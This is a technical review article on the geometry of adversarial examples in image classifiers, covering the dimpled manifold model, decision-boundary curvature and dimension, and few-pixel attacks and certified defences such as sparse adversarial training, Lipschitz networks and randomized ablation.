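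The model explains why a network can label a cat guacamole. Images of real cats and guacamole lie on the manifold, but the network also assigns one class or the other to vast regions of inputs above and below it, which look like neither. The model also explains why the change to the cat does not look green and mushy. A vector perpendicular to the manifold is usually spread over all the coordinates, so in CIFAR-10 a change of length 1 would move a typical coordinate by about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, which looks like faint noise.

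An appendix to the same paper weakens that last argument. Many published adversarial changes look like noise because the attack limits the maximum change to any pixel and so moves every pixel by the same amount. Attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the change concentrate it on and around the object.

### The boundary during training

Shamir and colleagues watched the decision boundary form in two-layer networks with 4,000 hidden units. The training points lay on a line in a plane in one experiment, and on a plane in three-dimensional space in the other. In both, the boundary moved close to the data within the first few passes through the training set, then slowly developed dimples.

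These manifolds have only one perpendicular direction, whereas the manifold of CIFAR-10 images has thousands. The researchers could not plot a boundary in 3,072 dimensions, so they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary while a ResNet-50 was training. The distance fell quickly at first and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the first phase of the model but is weak evidence for the second, because an average distance does not measure the boundary's shape. The distance was also small before training began, as one would expect from the theorems about random networks.

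### Attacks along the manifold and off it

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. They nudged each number in the code and recorded how the reconstruction changed. These changes span a flat approximation to the manifold near the image. Any adversarial change then splits into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it.

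The table gives the length of the whole change divided by the length of its part along the manifold. For a random vector, this ratio is about √(n/k), where n is the number of input coordinates and k is the dimension of the manifold. The last column comes from a separate test in which the attack could move only along the manifold.

| Data | Manifold dimensions, of input dimensions | Ratio for adversarial changes | Ratio for random vectors | Distance needed on the manifold, relative to an ordinary attack |
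|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

Adversarial changes are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but so are random ones, because the manifold has so few dimensions. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where adversarial changes are closer to perpendicular than random ones. On MNIST, they point along the manifold about twice as much as random vectors do. Shamir and colleagues suggest this is because a linear classifier already does well on MNIST.

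The distances in the last column mostly repeat the ratios in the third, so they add little evidence. If the score is linear near the image, an attack along the manifold can use only the part of the gradient that lies along it, so it has to go further by exactly that ratio. The two columns agree closely. A flat boundary at a random angle would produce similar figures, about 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5. The experiment therefore confirms that the easiest way across the boundary leads off the manifold, but it doesn't show whether the boundary is dimpled or is flat and at a random angle.

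The autoencoder also approximates the manifold only roughly. On CIFAR-10, its reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the original images, while an ordinary adversarial example was about 0.3 away. The mean squared error in the same paper implies a reconstruction distance of about 0.55, which is still larger than 0.3. The autoencoder may capture the manifold's orientation, but it can't locate the manifold precisely enough to show which side of it an adversarial example is on.

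The pictures are more persuasive. When an attack turned an "8" into a "2", the part of the change along the manifold darkened two strokes of the digit to open its loops. When an attack aimed to get a photograph of a plane classified as "ship", the same part turned the grass blue. The part perpendicular to the manifold was hard to interpret but caused nearly all of the change in the scores.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

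Leaving the manifold is the easiest way to fool a network, but in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele found adversarial examples on the manifold too. They argued that these are ordinary generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on images that could have appeared in a test set. Salvatore and colleagues cite this result as proof that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples. The concentric-spheres study also found errors on the surface the data came from.

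The dimpled manifold model allows for on-manifold adversarial examples but predicts that they are further away. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, on-manifold attacks needed an average Euclidean change of 1.87, well above the usual limit of 0.5. The model therefore mainly explains the closest adversarial examples. A network whose boundary stayed away from the manifold in every perpendicular direction could still make mistakes along the manifold.

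Few critics have addressed the dimpled manifold model directly. In the video *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Kilcher disagreed with the paper and discussed an alternative, the "Stretchy Feature Model". Shamir and colleagues say the main problem they left open is why adversarial examples transfer between networks. They hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will explain it.

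### A geometric reading of the wrong labels

The model offers an explanation of how a network learned to classify normal photographs by training on altered images with wrong labels. Suppose the unaltered images are at height 0, and the first network's boundary runs ε below each cat and ε above each bowl of guacamole. The attack moves each image by 2ε, which takes it across the boundary. The altered cats, now labelled guacamole, are at height −2ε, and the altered guacamole, now labelled cat, is at +2ε.

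A second network trains only on these altered images. Its boundary first follows the warped surface they lie on, then bends by ε to put each image on the side that matches its label. It passes ε above the altered cats, at height −ε, and ε below the altered guacamole, at height +ε. These are the same heights as the first network's boundary, so the second network labels ordinary cats and guacamole correctly.

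This reading depends on how far the second boundary bends. A flat boundary at height zero would also separate the altered images perfectly, since every image labeled "cat" is above it and every image labeled "guacamole" is below. All the original photographs would then lie on the boundary, and the second network would learn nothing useful about them. Nothing in the model implies a bend of ε in particular.

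Nakkiran's adversarial examples are a further difficulty. They also cross the first network's boundary after a small change, yet a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about normal images. An account with a single "up" direction can't distinguish them from ordinary adversarial examples. With thousands of perpendicular directions, some could be shared between networks and others specific to one network, but then transfer again needs explaining. Shamir and colleagues see their account as compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, and take the non-robust features to correspond to directions off the manifold.

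### How it differs from the 2019 argument

Although Adi Shamir is first author of both papers, they explain different things.

| | 2019 argument | Dimpled manifold model |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of distance | Hamming | Euclidean |
| Size of each change | Unlimited | Small |
| Number of classes | Sets the number of coordinates to change | Plays no part |
| Training data | No assumptions | Their shape decides where the boundary goes |

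Both accounts could be true of the same network. The 2019 argument concerns how many coordinates give control over the scores at any input, while the dimpled manifold model concerns how far the boundary is from real images. The model would not apply to a network that had never been trained on real images. For networks with more than two classes, it adds only that the boundaries between different pairs of classes have roughly perpendicular "up" directions.

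### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured where the boundary runs around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image they searched for the shortest change that produces any wrong label. They then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they had 50. They kept pixel values legal during the search because clipping illegal values afterwards, as some earlier studies had done, alters the angles between these changes. When Paiton and colleagues reproduced two such studies on 100 MNIST images, no two changes were still perpendicular after clipping.

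The next table shows how many of the 100 images kept their label after changes of various sizes in the first and tenth directions. It covers two ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5.

| Euclidean change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
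|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

In the ordinary network, every image had at least ten perpendicular directions in which a change of 0.5 altered the label. The distance to the boundary kept growing up to the fiftieth direction, but more and more slowly. Even in the fiftieth direction the change was hardly visible, whereas in the adversarially trained network people could notice it from about the twentieth.

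Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random mixtures of these directions and looked for the boundary along each. The distance usually changed smoothly from one direction to the next, with occasional stretches where the boundary was much further away. This is hard to reconcile with the early suggestion that adversarial examples lie in tiny isolated pockets. However, the results include only crossings at legal pixel values. For the ordinary network, such crossings could occur in as few as 40% of the sampled directions, so in many directions an attacker would leave the range of legal images before reaching the boundary.

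Fifty directions are also more than a flat boundary allows. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so every direction perpendicular to that route runs parallel to the boundary. With nine wrong classes and a flat boundary for each, an exact search would find at most nine directions. Either the boundary bends, or the search missed some of the shortest routes and found several longer ones instead. Paiton and colleagues describe their distances as upper limits, so longer routes probably account for some of the extra directions.

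The dimpled manifold model does not predict this result. In its simplest form, the model has two classes and a boundary that is almost flat near each image, so there is one short way across. The measurements match the model's prediction that the boundary is close, but they suggest a more complicated shape than a single dimpled sheet.

### How much the boundary curves

The curvature of a surface in a given direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the surface in that direction, so a sphere of radius 10 has a curvature of 0.1 in every direction. At each point, the boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each dimension of the boundary. Because a ReLU network's boundary bends only at the edges of cells, Paiton and colleagues used a smooth activation function, which hardly affected accuracy.

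At every boundary point measured, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In the ordinary network, it curved away on average. The curvature was much greater in the directions the attack found than in randomly chosen ones. It was also greater between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places. The choice between ordinary and adversarial training mattered far more for the curvature than the network's design or test accuracy.

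Paiton and colleagues checked their formula, and two earlier ones, on spheres of known curvature. Their own was accurate to within rounding error. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had an average error of about 150,000 for a radius of 10 in ten dimensions, where the correct answer is 0.1. That formula omits scaling the gradient to length 1.

The other formula, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, is better than the comparison suggests. In every test, its average error equals the correct curvature divided by the number of dimensions. An extra curvature of zero among otherwise correct values would produce exactly this error, and the formula does return one extra value, because it includes the direction perpendicular to the surface. With 3,072 dimensions, the effect on an average is negligible, so this correction gives little reason to distrust earlier measurements that used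 the 2016 formula.

### The size of the boundary

A boundary's area is another clue to its shape, since a crumpled surface has more area than a smooth one. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate this area by sampling random points and counting how many are within a small distance ε of the boundary. These points lie in a thin layer on both sides of the boundary. The layer's volume is about 2ε times the boundary's area, by a formula Hermann Weyl published in 1939. The paper calls the area a volume because the boundary has n − 1 dimensions. The count's precision depends on the number of samples, not the number of dimensions.

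The researchers propose measuring the boundary in three regions: the whole cube of possible images, the areas around training images, and the areas around boundary points that lie between training images of different classes. They varied the amount of dropout on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks with smaller boundaries were more accurate, but in fully connected networks the relationship varied by task.

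These results concern accuracy on unaltered images. A small boundary can still be very close to the data, like a flat sheet pressed against the manifold. The measurement also relies on the fast gradient sign method, which often fails far from the training data because the gradient there can be almost zero. This problem, which Burfitt and colleagues warn of, makes the figures for the whole cube the least reliable.

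### The dimension of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues studied the regions on either side of the boundary. They defined a class's perceptual manifold as all the legal inputs that a network places in that class with a probability above 90%. To sample it, they adjusted random noise until the probability passed this threshold, much as they did with CLIP.

Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If the samples have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along perpendicular directions, it is

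(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. The measure largely ignores directions with little variance, so one variance of 100 and a thousand of 0.01 give only about 1.2. This helps explain why the measure is about 10 for the images in a CIFAR-10 class, although it takes 216 directions to account for 95% of the variation in the whole collection.

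The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2⁻ᵈ. This probability is one in four in two dimensions and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. Estimating a high dimension this way takes an enormous number of samples, so the results are lower limits. The measure gives a dimension of about 20 for natural images and at least 500 for the class regions of an ordinary network.

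The participation ratio of those class regions, about 3,060 of 3,072, is hard to interpret because the search starts from noise, and a million samples of noise alone would score about 3,063. The search evidently moves the noise so little that almost all of its variation remains. The result still shows that nearly every random input is close to one the network confidently labels "cat", but it describes the surroundings of random noise more directly than those of photographs. The same caution applies to ImageNet, where class regions scored over 130,000 of 150,528 and a million samples of noise would score about 130,800.

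CLIP gave a similar result. When the target text was a string of random letters instead of "a photo of a bedroom", the dimension was about the same. The dimension of at least 135,000 is therefore little evidence of what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with more dimensions fills more of the space, which brings it closer to every image. Their formula describes an ellipsoid with d dimensions, randomly placed in a cube with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to it is about

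(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Two random points differ by an average of 1/6 per coordinate in squared distance, which is 512 in total for CIFAR-10. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so the point can't get any closer in these. In the other d directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance.

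The paper draws the radii evenly from between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3.

| Dimensions of the ellipsoid | Average squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470 | 21.7 |
| 2,000 | 179 | 13.4 |
| 3,060 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 3.3 |

(For the last row, the paper quotes a squared distance of about 50. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which ignores its short axes and so makes it seem closer.)

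Paiton and colleagues found most boundaries of an ordinary network at distances of 0.1 to 0.25. Even at full dimension, the formula's distance is more than ten times as large, so dimension alone doesn't explain how close adversarial examples are. The formula also predicts that reducing the dimension from 250 to 20 would barely help, increasing the distance by only 4%.

### The trend over 18 networks

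Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found that those with higher robust accuracy had class regions with fewer dimensions. The regions averaged about 250 dimensions in the most robust networks. Much of the drop occurs at the upper end of robust accuracy. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the regions still had between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions, depending on the class. In one with 71%, the horse region had 140, the dog region 133 and the deer region 80. Samples from these three regions were recognisable as the animals, whereas samples from high-dimensional regions looked like noise. A set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

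The link between lower-dimensional class regions and robustness is a correlation. None of the networks had been trained to have low-dimensional class regions, and nobody has yet reduced the dimension on its own to see whether that makes a network more robust. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and increase robustness separately. The sample is also slightly incomplete, because the researchers avoided networks whose gradients made sampling too slow, and the search failed for one class in each of two other networks.

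The 90% threshold is also a problem because it selects fairly typical inputs for an ordinary network and extreme ones for a robust network. Ordinary networks often assign more than 95% confidence to the correct class of a test image, while robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70%. Extreme inputs probably fill a smaller region that is harder to reach, which would lower the dimension even if the decision boundary were the same. Comparing each network at its own typical confidence would remove this difference.

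Distance followed the same trend. In the networks whose confident regions had the fewest dimensions, the search travelled a squared distance of about 600 from random noise to a class region, and only slightly less from natural images. By comparison, a change of 8/255 in every coordinate has a squared length of 3. The network with 71% robust accuracy still mislabels 29% of test images within that limit, including those it gets wrong without an attack. An attacker only needs to cross the boundary, not reach an input that the network labels with 90% confidence. The dimension of the confident regions may indicate how well a network has learned its classes, but it does not directly measure how close the nearest error is.

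### Does adversarial training only deepen the dimples?

Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training leaves the boundary mostly unchanged but deepens its dimples. If an attack moves each training image slightly off the manifold and training keeps the original label, the boundary has to move at least that much further out. The distances measured in ResNet-50 fit this well. The nearest boundary was typically about 0.1 from the image in the ordinary model, and roughly 0.8 after training with changes of up to 0.5.

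The curvature is harder to explain. Deepening a dimple without widening it makes it bend more sharply. In the formula with the cosine wave, a boundary with dimples 0.1 deep has a curvature of about 1 at the bottom of each dimple, and one with dimples 0.8 deep has about 8. Shamir and colleagues also expected sharper bends and used them to explain why adversarial training can reduce accuracy, but Paiton and colleagues found a flatter boundary.

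The two could still be compatible if the dimples bend more sharply only in the few directions along the manifold while the boundary flattens in the thousands of others. Paiton and colleagues did not measure the directions along the manifold separately, so nobody knows whether this happens. Even if it does, the model does not include flattening in so many directions.

The class regions are also hard to explain if adversarial training moves the boundary only near natural images. Random noise is at least 16 away from any given photograph on average, because each of the 3,072 coordinates contributes at least 1/12 to the squared distance. Moving the boundary by less than 1 near the manifold should have little effect that far away. But searches that start from noise travel much further in robust networks and end in regions with far fewer dimensions. The confidence threshold may account for part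 of this difference, but it would not easily explain why some of the samples start to look like horses and dogs. Adversarial training seems to change what a network responds to across much of the input space, as the account based on non-robust features would predict.

### Are all classes close because their regions are huge?

Salvatore and colleagues propose that every class is near every image because each class region fills so much of the space. But a region can have many dimensions and still be far from some images. Suppose a classifier labels CIFAR-10 images "bright" or "dark" depending on whether their average brightness is above or below 0.5. Both regions extend in all 3,072 dimensions, yet changing the label of an image with an average brightness of 0.7 to "dark" takes a Euclidean change of at least 11.

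The number of available directions is a better explanation. Every wrong class can be close to an image if each has a direction in which its score quickly catches up with the correct class's score. Countries on a map share two dimensions, but a 3,072-dimensional space has room for nine perpendicular directions, one for each wrong class, and even for a thousand.

Measurements of targeted attacks fit this picture. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares targeted and untargeted attacks on two image datasets at four resolutions. Reaching a chosen class took 2.2 to 3.8 times the mean squared error of reaching any wrong class, or about 1.5 to 2 times the distance, and up to 2.5 times the distance in the worst cases. Most classes are therefore not much further away than the nearest one.

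Paiton and colleagues also found several wrong classes around a typical image, although their search did not target a particular class. Adversarial training made the mixture of nearby classes more even for eight of the ten original classes in the ResNet-50, and for six of ten in a larger network. It moves the boundary as a whole farther from the image without leaving a single class as the only neighbour.

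A classifier could have a separate direction for each class and still keep every boundary far from natural images, if the gradients of its scores were small compared with the gaps between the scores. Random starting weights, the preference for small weights and useful non-robust features are all possible reasons why trained networks have boundaries close to natural images.

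## What the geometric account implies for defences

Shamir and colleagues (2019) conjecture that if a defence leaves the number of classes unchanged and the network piecewise linear, attackers will find new targeted adversarial examples that differ from the original image in only a few coordinates. They apply this conjecture to defences that add layers, change a network's structure or use adversarial training.

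The reasoning is simplest for defences that add layers, such as an autoencoder that cleans up a classifier's input. If both networks are piecewise linear, as they are with ReLUs, so is their combination. The result is a deeper network with the same m class scores, and the 2019 argument is meant to hold at any depth. Gu and Rigazio had already found in 2014 that their autoencoders removed much of the adversarial noise, but that even smaller changes could fool the autoencoder and classifier together.

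### Legal values and unlimited ones

The forecast has a strong reading, in which the changed coordinates can take any value, as in the 2019 argument. It also has a practical reading, in which pixels must keep legal values because an image classifier normally receives no others.

A defender can use two ReLUs per coordinate to make out-of-range pixel values no more effective than values in the legal range of 0 to 1. The function relu(x) − relu(x − 1) equals x within that range, 0 below it and 1 above it. A first layer that clips every coordinate this way keeps the network piecewise linear and the number of classes the same, but a pixel value of 1,000 now has the same effect as a value of 1. If a network withstands every legal change to k pixels, the same network with clipping withstands changes of any size to k pixels.

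Clipping defeats the path-following method because a coordinate outside the legal range no longer affects the scores. Its column in the local matrix contains only zeros, so the matrix is singular whatever the weights are, just as it is when a layer has too few active units.

With clipping, the classifier that labels images "bright" or "dark" by their number of white pixels can use the sum of the 784 pixel values as its score for "bright" and a constant 391.5 as its score for "dark". Because there are two classes, changing three coordinates should be enough by the 2019 argument, but a digit with 100 white pixels on a black background requires 292 changes, whatever values the attacker uses. The prediction therefore can't hold for every piecewise linear classifier. It might still hold for classifiers that recognise digits or photographs, which have to respond to much finer patterns than average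 brightness.

### Training on images with changed pixels

Results for ordinary adversarial training fit the geometric account's prediction fairly well. Networks trained against small changes to every pixel mislabel most CIFAR-10 images when an attacker can recolour 20 pixels. Sparse adversarial training, in which the training attack changes a limited number of pixels, does much better.

The basic method, sAT, attacks each training image and trains the network to label the result correctly. The attack gives every pixel a continuous weight that represents whether to change it, then alternates between gradient steps on these weights and on the new colours. On CIFAR-10, the attack may change up to 120 pixels during training, six times as many as in the usual test. A second method, sTRADES, combines the ordinary loss on the unaltered image with a penalty for any difference between the network's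 predictions before and after the attack.

In the November 2026 evaluation, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the sTRADES network still classified 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after attacks on 20 pixels (60 coordinates), although the 2019 argument predicts that 11 coordinates are enough. On ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with a hundred classes, Zhong and colleagues report that an sAT network had a robust accuracy of 61.2% when attackers could change 200 pixels (600 coordinates), although the argument predicts that 101 coordinates are enough. Both are ReLU networks with the usual number of classes, so these results go against the practical reading of the forecast.

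Zhong and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation this training needs by using one attack step per image instead of 20. At first this failed completely. One sAT network classified 90.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack used in its training, but none under stronger attacks. The one-step attack had chosen poor pixels to change. Making its changes smaller exposed no comparable weakness. When training against small changes to every pixel fails in a similar way, the cause is that the changes are the wrong size.

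Their analysis suggests why few-pixel training is unstable. A slight change in the network's weights can make an entirely different set of pixels the most damaging, and the gradient of the training loss then jumps. Their 2025 variants smooth the loss with soft labels, which replace the single correct answer with a moving average of the network's earlier predictions. Most of the variants also add random noise to the training images.

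| Training method | Attack steps | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 20 | 84.5% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| sAT, soft labels | 20 | 80.4% | 55.5% | 5 h 24 min |
| sTRADES | 20 | 89.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| sTRADES, soft labels and noise | 20 | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| sTRADES, soft labels and noise | 1 | 82.5% | 63.0% | 50 min |

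For sTRADES, the additions raise robust accuracy by 3.8 points but lower ordinary accuracy by 7.6. These figures come from the older three-attack test. The 2026 evaluation did not include the new variants, so a stronger attack may lower their scores by several points, as it did for plain sTRADES.

### Proofs for ordinary networks

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so a better attack might still show that the forecast was right. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular image alters its label, so certified accuracy is a lower limit.

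*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) obtains certificates with interval bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, the range of values an attacker could produce in each unit. If the attacker may change ten pixels, the range for a first-layer unit depends on the ten pixels that can affect it most. Suppose two units have weight vectors of length 1, and one spreads its weight evenly over 784 pixels and the other over ten. If the image is black, changing ten pixels can shift the first unit's input by at most 10/28, or 0.36, and the second's by at most 3.2.

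The table compares randomised ablation, which takes a vote over random subsets of the pixels, with networks trained to keep these ranges narrow.

| Data and method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified, 10 changed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, interval bounds | 95.2% | 86.8% |
| MNIST, randomised ablation | 96.7% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, interval bounds | 37.0% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, randomised ablation | 78.3% | 45.0% |

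The MNIST network in the first row is small and fully connected. For 86.8% of test images, no legal change to ten pixels can alter its classification. Adding a clipping layer would extend this guarantee to pixel values of any size. Ten is one short of the predicted 11, so this result alone does not refute the prediction, but it comes close to doing so. On CIFAR-10, the same approach makes the network too inaccurate to be useful.

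Convolutional networks did worse under interval bounds. On MNIST, with four changed pixels, certified accuracy was 75.9% for the convolutional network and 90.8% for the fully connected one. A likely reason is that a unit with a small filter receives only a few pixels, so each pixel can have a large effect on it.

A verifier can also decide exactly whether a trained network withstands every change to a few pixels. The work grows quickly with the number of pixels changed, because an MNIST image has 80 million sets of three pixels and nearly 16 billion sets of four. CoVerD, the leading verifier of this kind, checks larger sets that together contain every small one. If the network withstands every legal change to a large set, it also withstands every legal change to the small sets inside it. If not, CoVerD splits the large set and tries again.

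Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, made this search 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests by adding up only the largest possible pixel effects, much as in the example with two units. Some images still took hours on eight graphics processors. They also report exact results for changes to one pixel. A small CIFAR-10 network classified 70 of 100 images correctly, and 61 of these withstood every such change. On each of five MNIST networks, 93 to 97 of 100 images withstood them all.

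### Limiting the slope

A defender can also obtain a guarantee by limiting how steeply a network's scores can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if moving its input by a distance s never changes its output by more than Ks. If the sign of one score f(x) decides between two labels, no change shorter than |f(x)|/K can alter the label. With more classes, the defender calculates this distance for each wrong class and takes the smallest. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, this guarantee requires only one run of the network.

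A good value of K is hard to find for a deep network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid limit, but often a very loose one. If each of 20 layers can stretch some direction by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 3,300, even if the layers don't all stretch the same direction. Designers therefore use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so that each layer has a constant of exactly 1.

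*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains orthogonal matrices directly, using small updates that keep them orthogonal. It also replaces convolutions with shifts of the image. It proves that a single-channel convolution, with the image's opposite edges joined, preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. This design works with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier slope-limited networks had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, it improved certified accuracy by up to 8% at a Euclidean radius of 1.

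A Euclidean guarantee offers little assurance against large changes to a few pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing k greyscale pixels from black to white moves the image by √k, so a radius of r covers every change to k pixels only if k is below r². A radius of 0.5 or 1 therefore doesn't cover every change to even one greyscale pixel. Changing one colour pixel can move the image by as much as √3.

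| Pixels changed | Radius needed, greyscale | Radius needed, colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1 | More than 1.7 |
| 10 | More than 3.2 | More than 5.5 |
| 20 | More than 4.5 | More than 7.7 |

These figures allow for the worst case. If every pixel of a greyscale image is exactly mid-grey, each can change by at most 0.5, and the condition becomes k < 4r². A radius of 0.5 still covers no pixels, and a radius of 1 covers three.

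A Euclidean slope limit also doesn't make a network spread its sensitivity across many pixels. For example, a linear score with a weight of 0.5 on four pixels and zero elsewhere has a Lipschitz constant of 1. To resist few-pixel attacks, a network has to limit how much its scores change per unit of L1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel changes). Changing k greyscale pixels within the legal range gives an L1 distance of at most k, so an L1 radius above k covers every such change.

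*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, which would cover any change to one colour pixel. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. However, the new method uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate how random noise affects the output, so its figures are strict guarantees only if it also accounts for the approximation error. The size of the improvement is another reason for caution.

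### Why median filters resist a few changes

Shamir and colleagues allow two possible exceptions to their forecast. The first is a filter such as the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. They write that such filters are usually discontinuous and so break the path from one set of scores to another into many isolated pieces.

A median is in fact continuous and piecewise linear. The larger of two numbers a and b is a + relu(b − a), and a similar formula gives the smaller. The median of a, b and c is

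max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c)),

and longer combinations of the same operations give the median of nine numbers. A defender can therefore build a median filter entirely from ReLUs. The filtered network has the same number of classes and is still piecewise linear, so by the terms of the forecast it should be as vulnerable as any other.

The filter can still help, because changing a few pixels often has no effect on a median. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels have the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Their median is 0.3, and it stays there if an attacker changes any one of them to any value. Changing four can move the median, but only within the range of the five unchanged values, and the attacker needs to change five to set it freely.

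An attacker can respond by grouping the changes. With 3-by-3 windows, changing a solid block of 4 by 5 pixels gives the attacker full control over 16 pixels of the filtered image, all but the block's four corners. If the same 20 changes are far apart, the attacker controls none. The filter therefore turns an attack on scattered pixels into an attack with a small patch, so its value depends on how well the network withstands patches. Osadchy and colleagues, who proposed the filter as a defence in 2017, also showed how to build adversarial examples that survive it, as Shamir and colleagues note, but those examples change many pixels.

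*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) cites several related defences, including a denoiser and a method that reconstructs the image. An attacker who knows about such a filter can include it when computing the attack, as with Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders.

### Random noise

The other possible exception is adding random noise to the input. The attacker then doesn't know the exact starting point, and a route through the cells that works from one point may fail from another. Shamir and colleagues warn that the noise must be random enough that an attacker can't try every possibility, and that adding it may reduce accuracy.

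Noise gives little protection if an adversarial change has a similar effect on nearby inputs. If a linear classifier has a weight vector of length 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who pushes the score to −0.3, instead of stopping just below zero, still gets the wrong label 99.9% of the time. If one pixel has a weight of 0.5, the attacker only has to change that pixel by a further 0.6.

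Shamir and colleagues cite a defence by Xie and colleagues that randomly resizes and pads the image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated it in 2018 by following the average gradient over many random draws, which yields changes that fool the classifier on most draws. Randomised defences have held up better when the defender also averages over many draws and can prove a limit on how far an attacker could shift the average.

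### Voting on random subsets of pixels

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) delete pixels instead of adding noise to them. Their method keeps a small random subset of an image's pixels, blanks out the rest and uses a network to label the result. It repeats this with thousands of subsets and returns the most common label. The network is trained on images with missing pixels. Each grey value v is encoded as the pair (v, 1 − v), so black is (0, 1) and white is (1, 0), while (0, 0) marks a missing pixel.

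The proof is short. If a subset contains none of the pixels an attacker changed, the network receives exactly the same input as before and gives the same vote. Only subsets with at least one changed pixel can vote differently. If the image has n pixels, the method keeps s of them and the attacker changes k, the share of such subsets is

1 − C(n − k, s)/C(n, s).

A random subset of 45 pixels from a 784-pixel MNIST image has a 37.8% chance of including at least one of 8 changed pixels. A label with more than 87.8% of the votes across all such subsets is therefore certain to keep its majority. In practice, Levine and Feizi estimate the vote share from 10,000 random subsets, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

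Keeping more pixels makes each vote more accurate but lets the attacker affect more votes. The last column of the table gives the median certificate, the largest number of changed pixels that at least half of the test images provably withstand.

| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy on unaltered images | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 pixels) | 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| | 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
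| | 100 | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 25 | 68.4% | 6 |
| | 75 | 78.3% | 7 |
| | 150 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet (50,176 pixels) | 500 | 52.8% | 0 |
| | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 |
| | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 |

Without the defence, the same kinds of network had accuracies of 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet, so the networks with the best certificates were about 15 points less accurate on each. On MNIST, the strongest attack Levine and Feizi tried had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool the defended network, compared with 9 for an ordinary one. The true number is between the proven 8 and the 31 this attack needed.

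The proof puts no limit on the values of the changed pixels, and the number of classes does not appear in it. Half of the CIFAR-10 test images withstand changes to seven colour pixels, which have 21 coordinates, almost twice the predicted 11.

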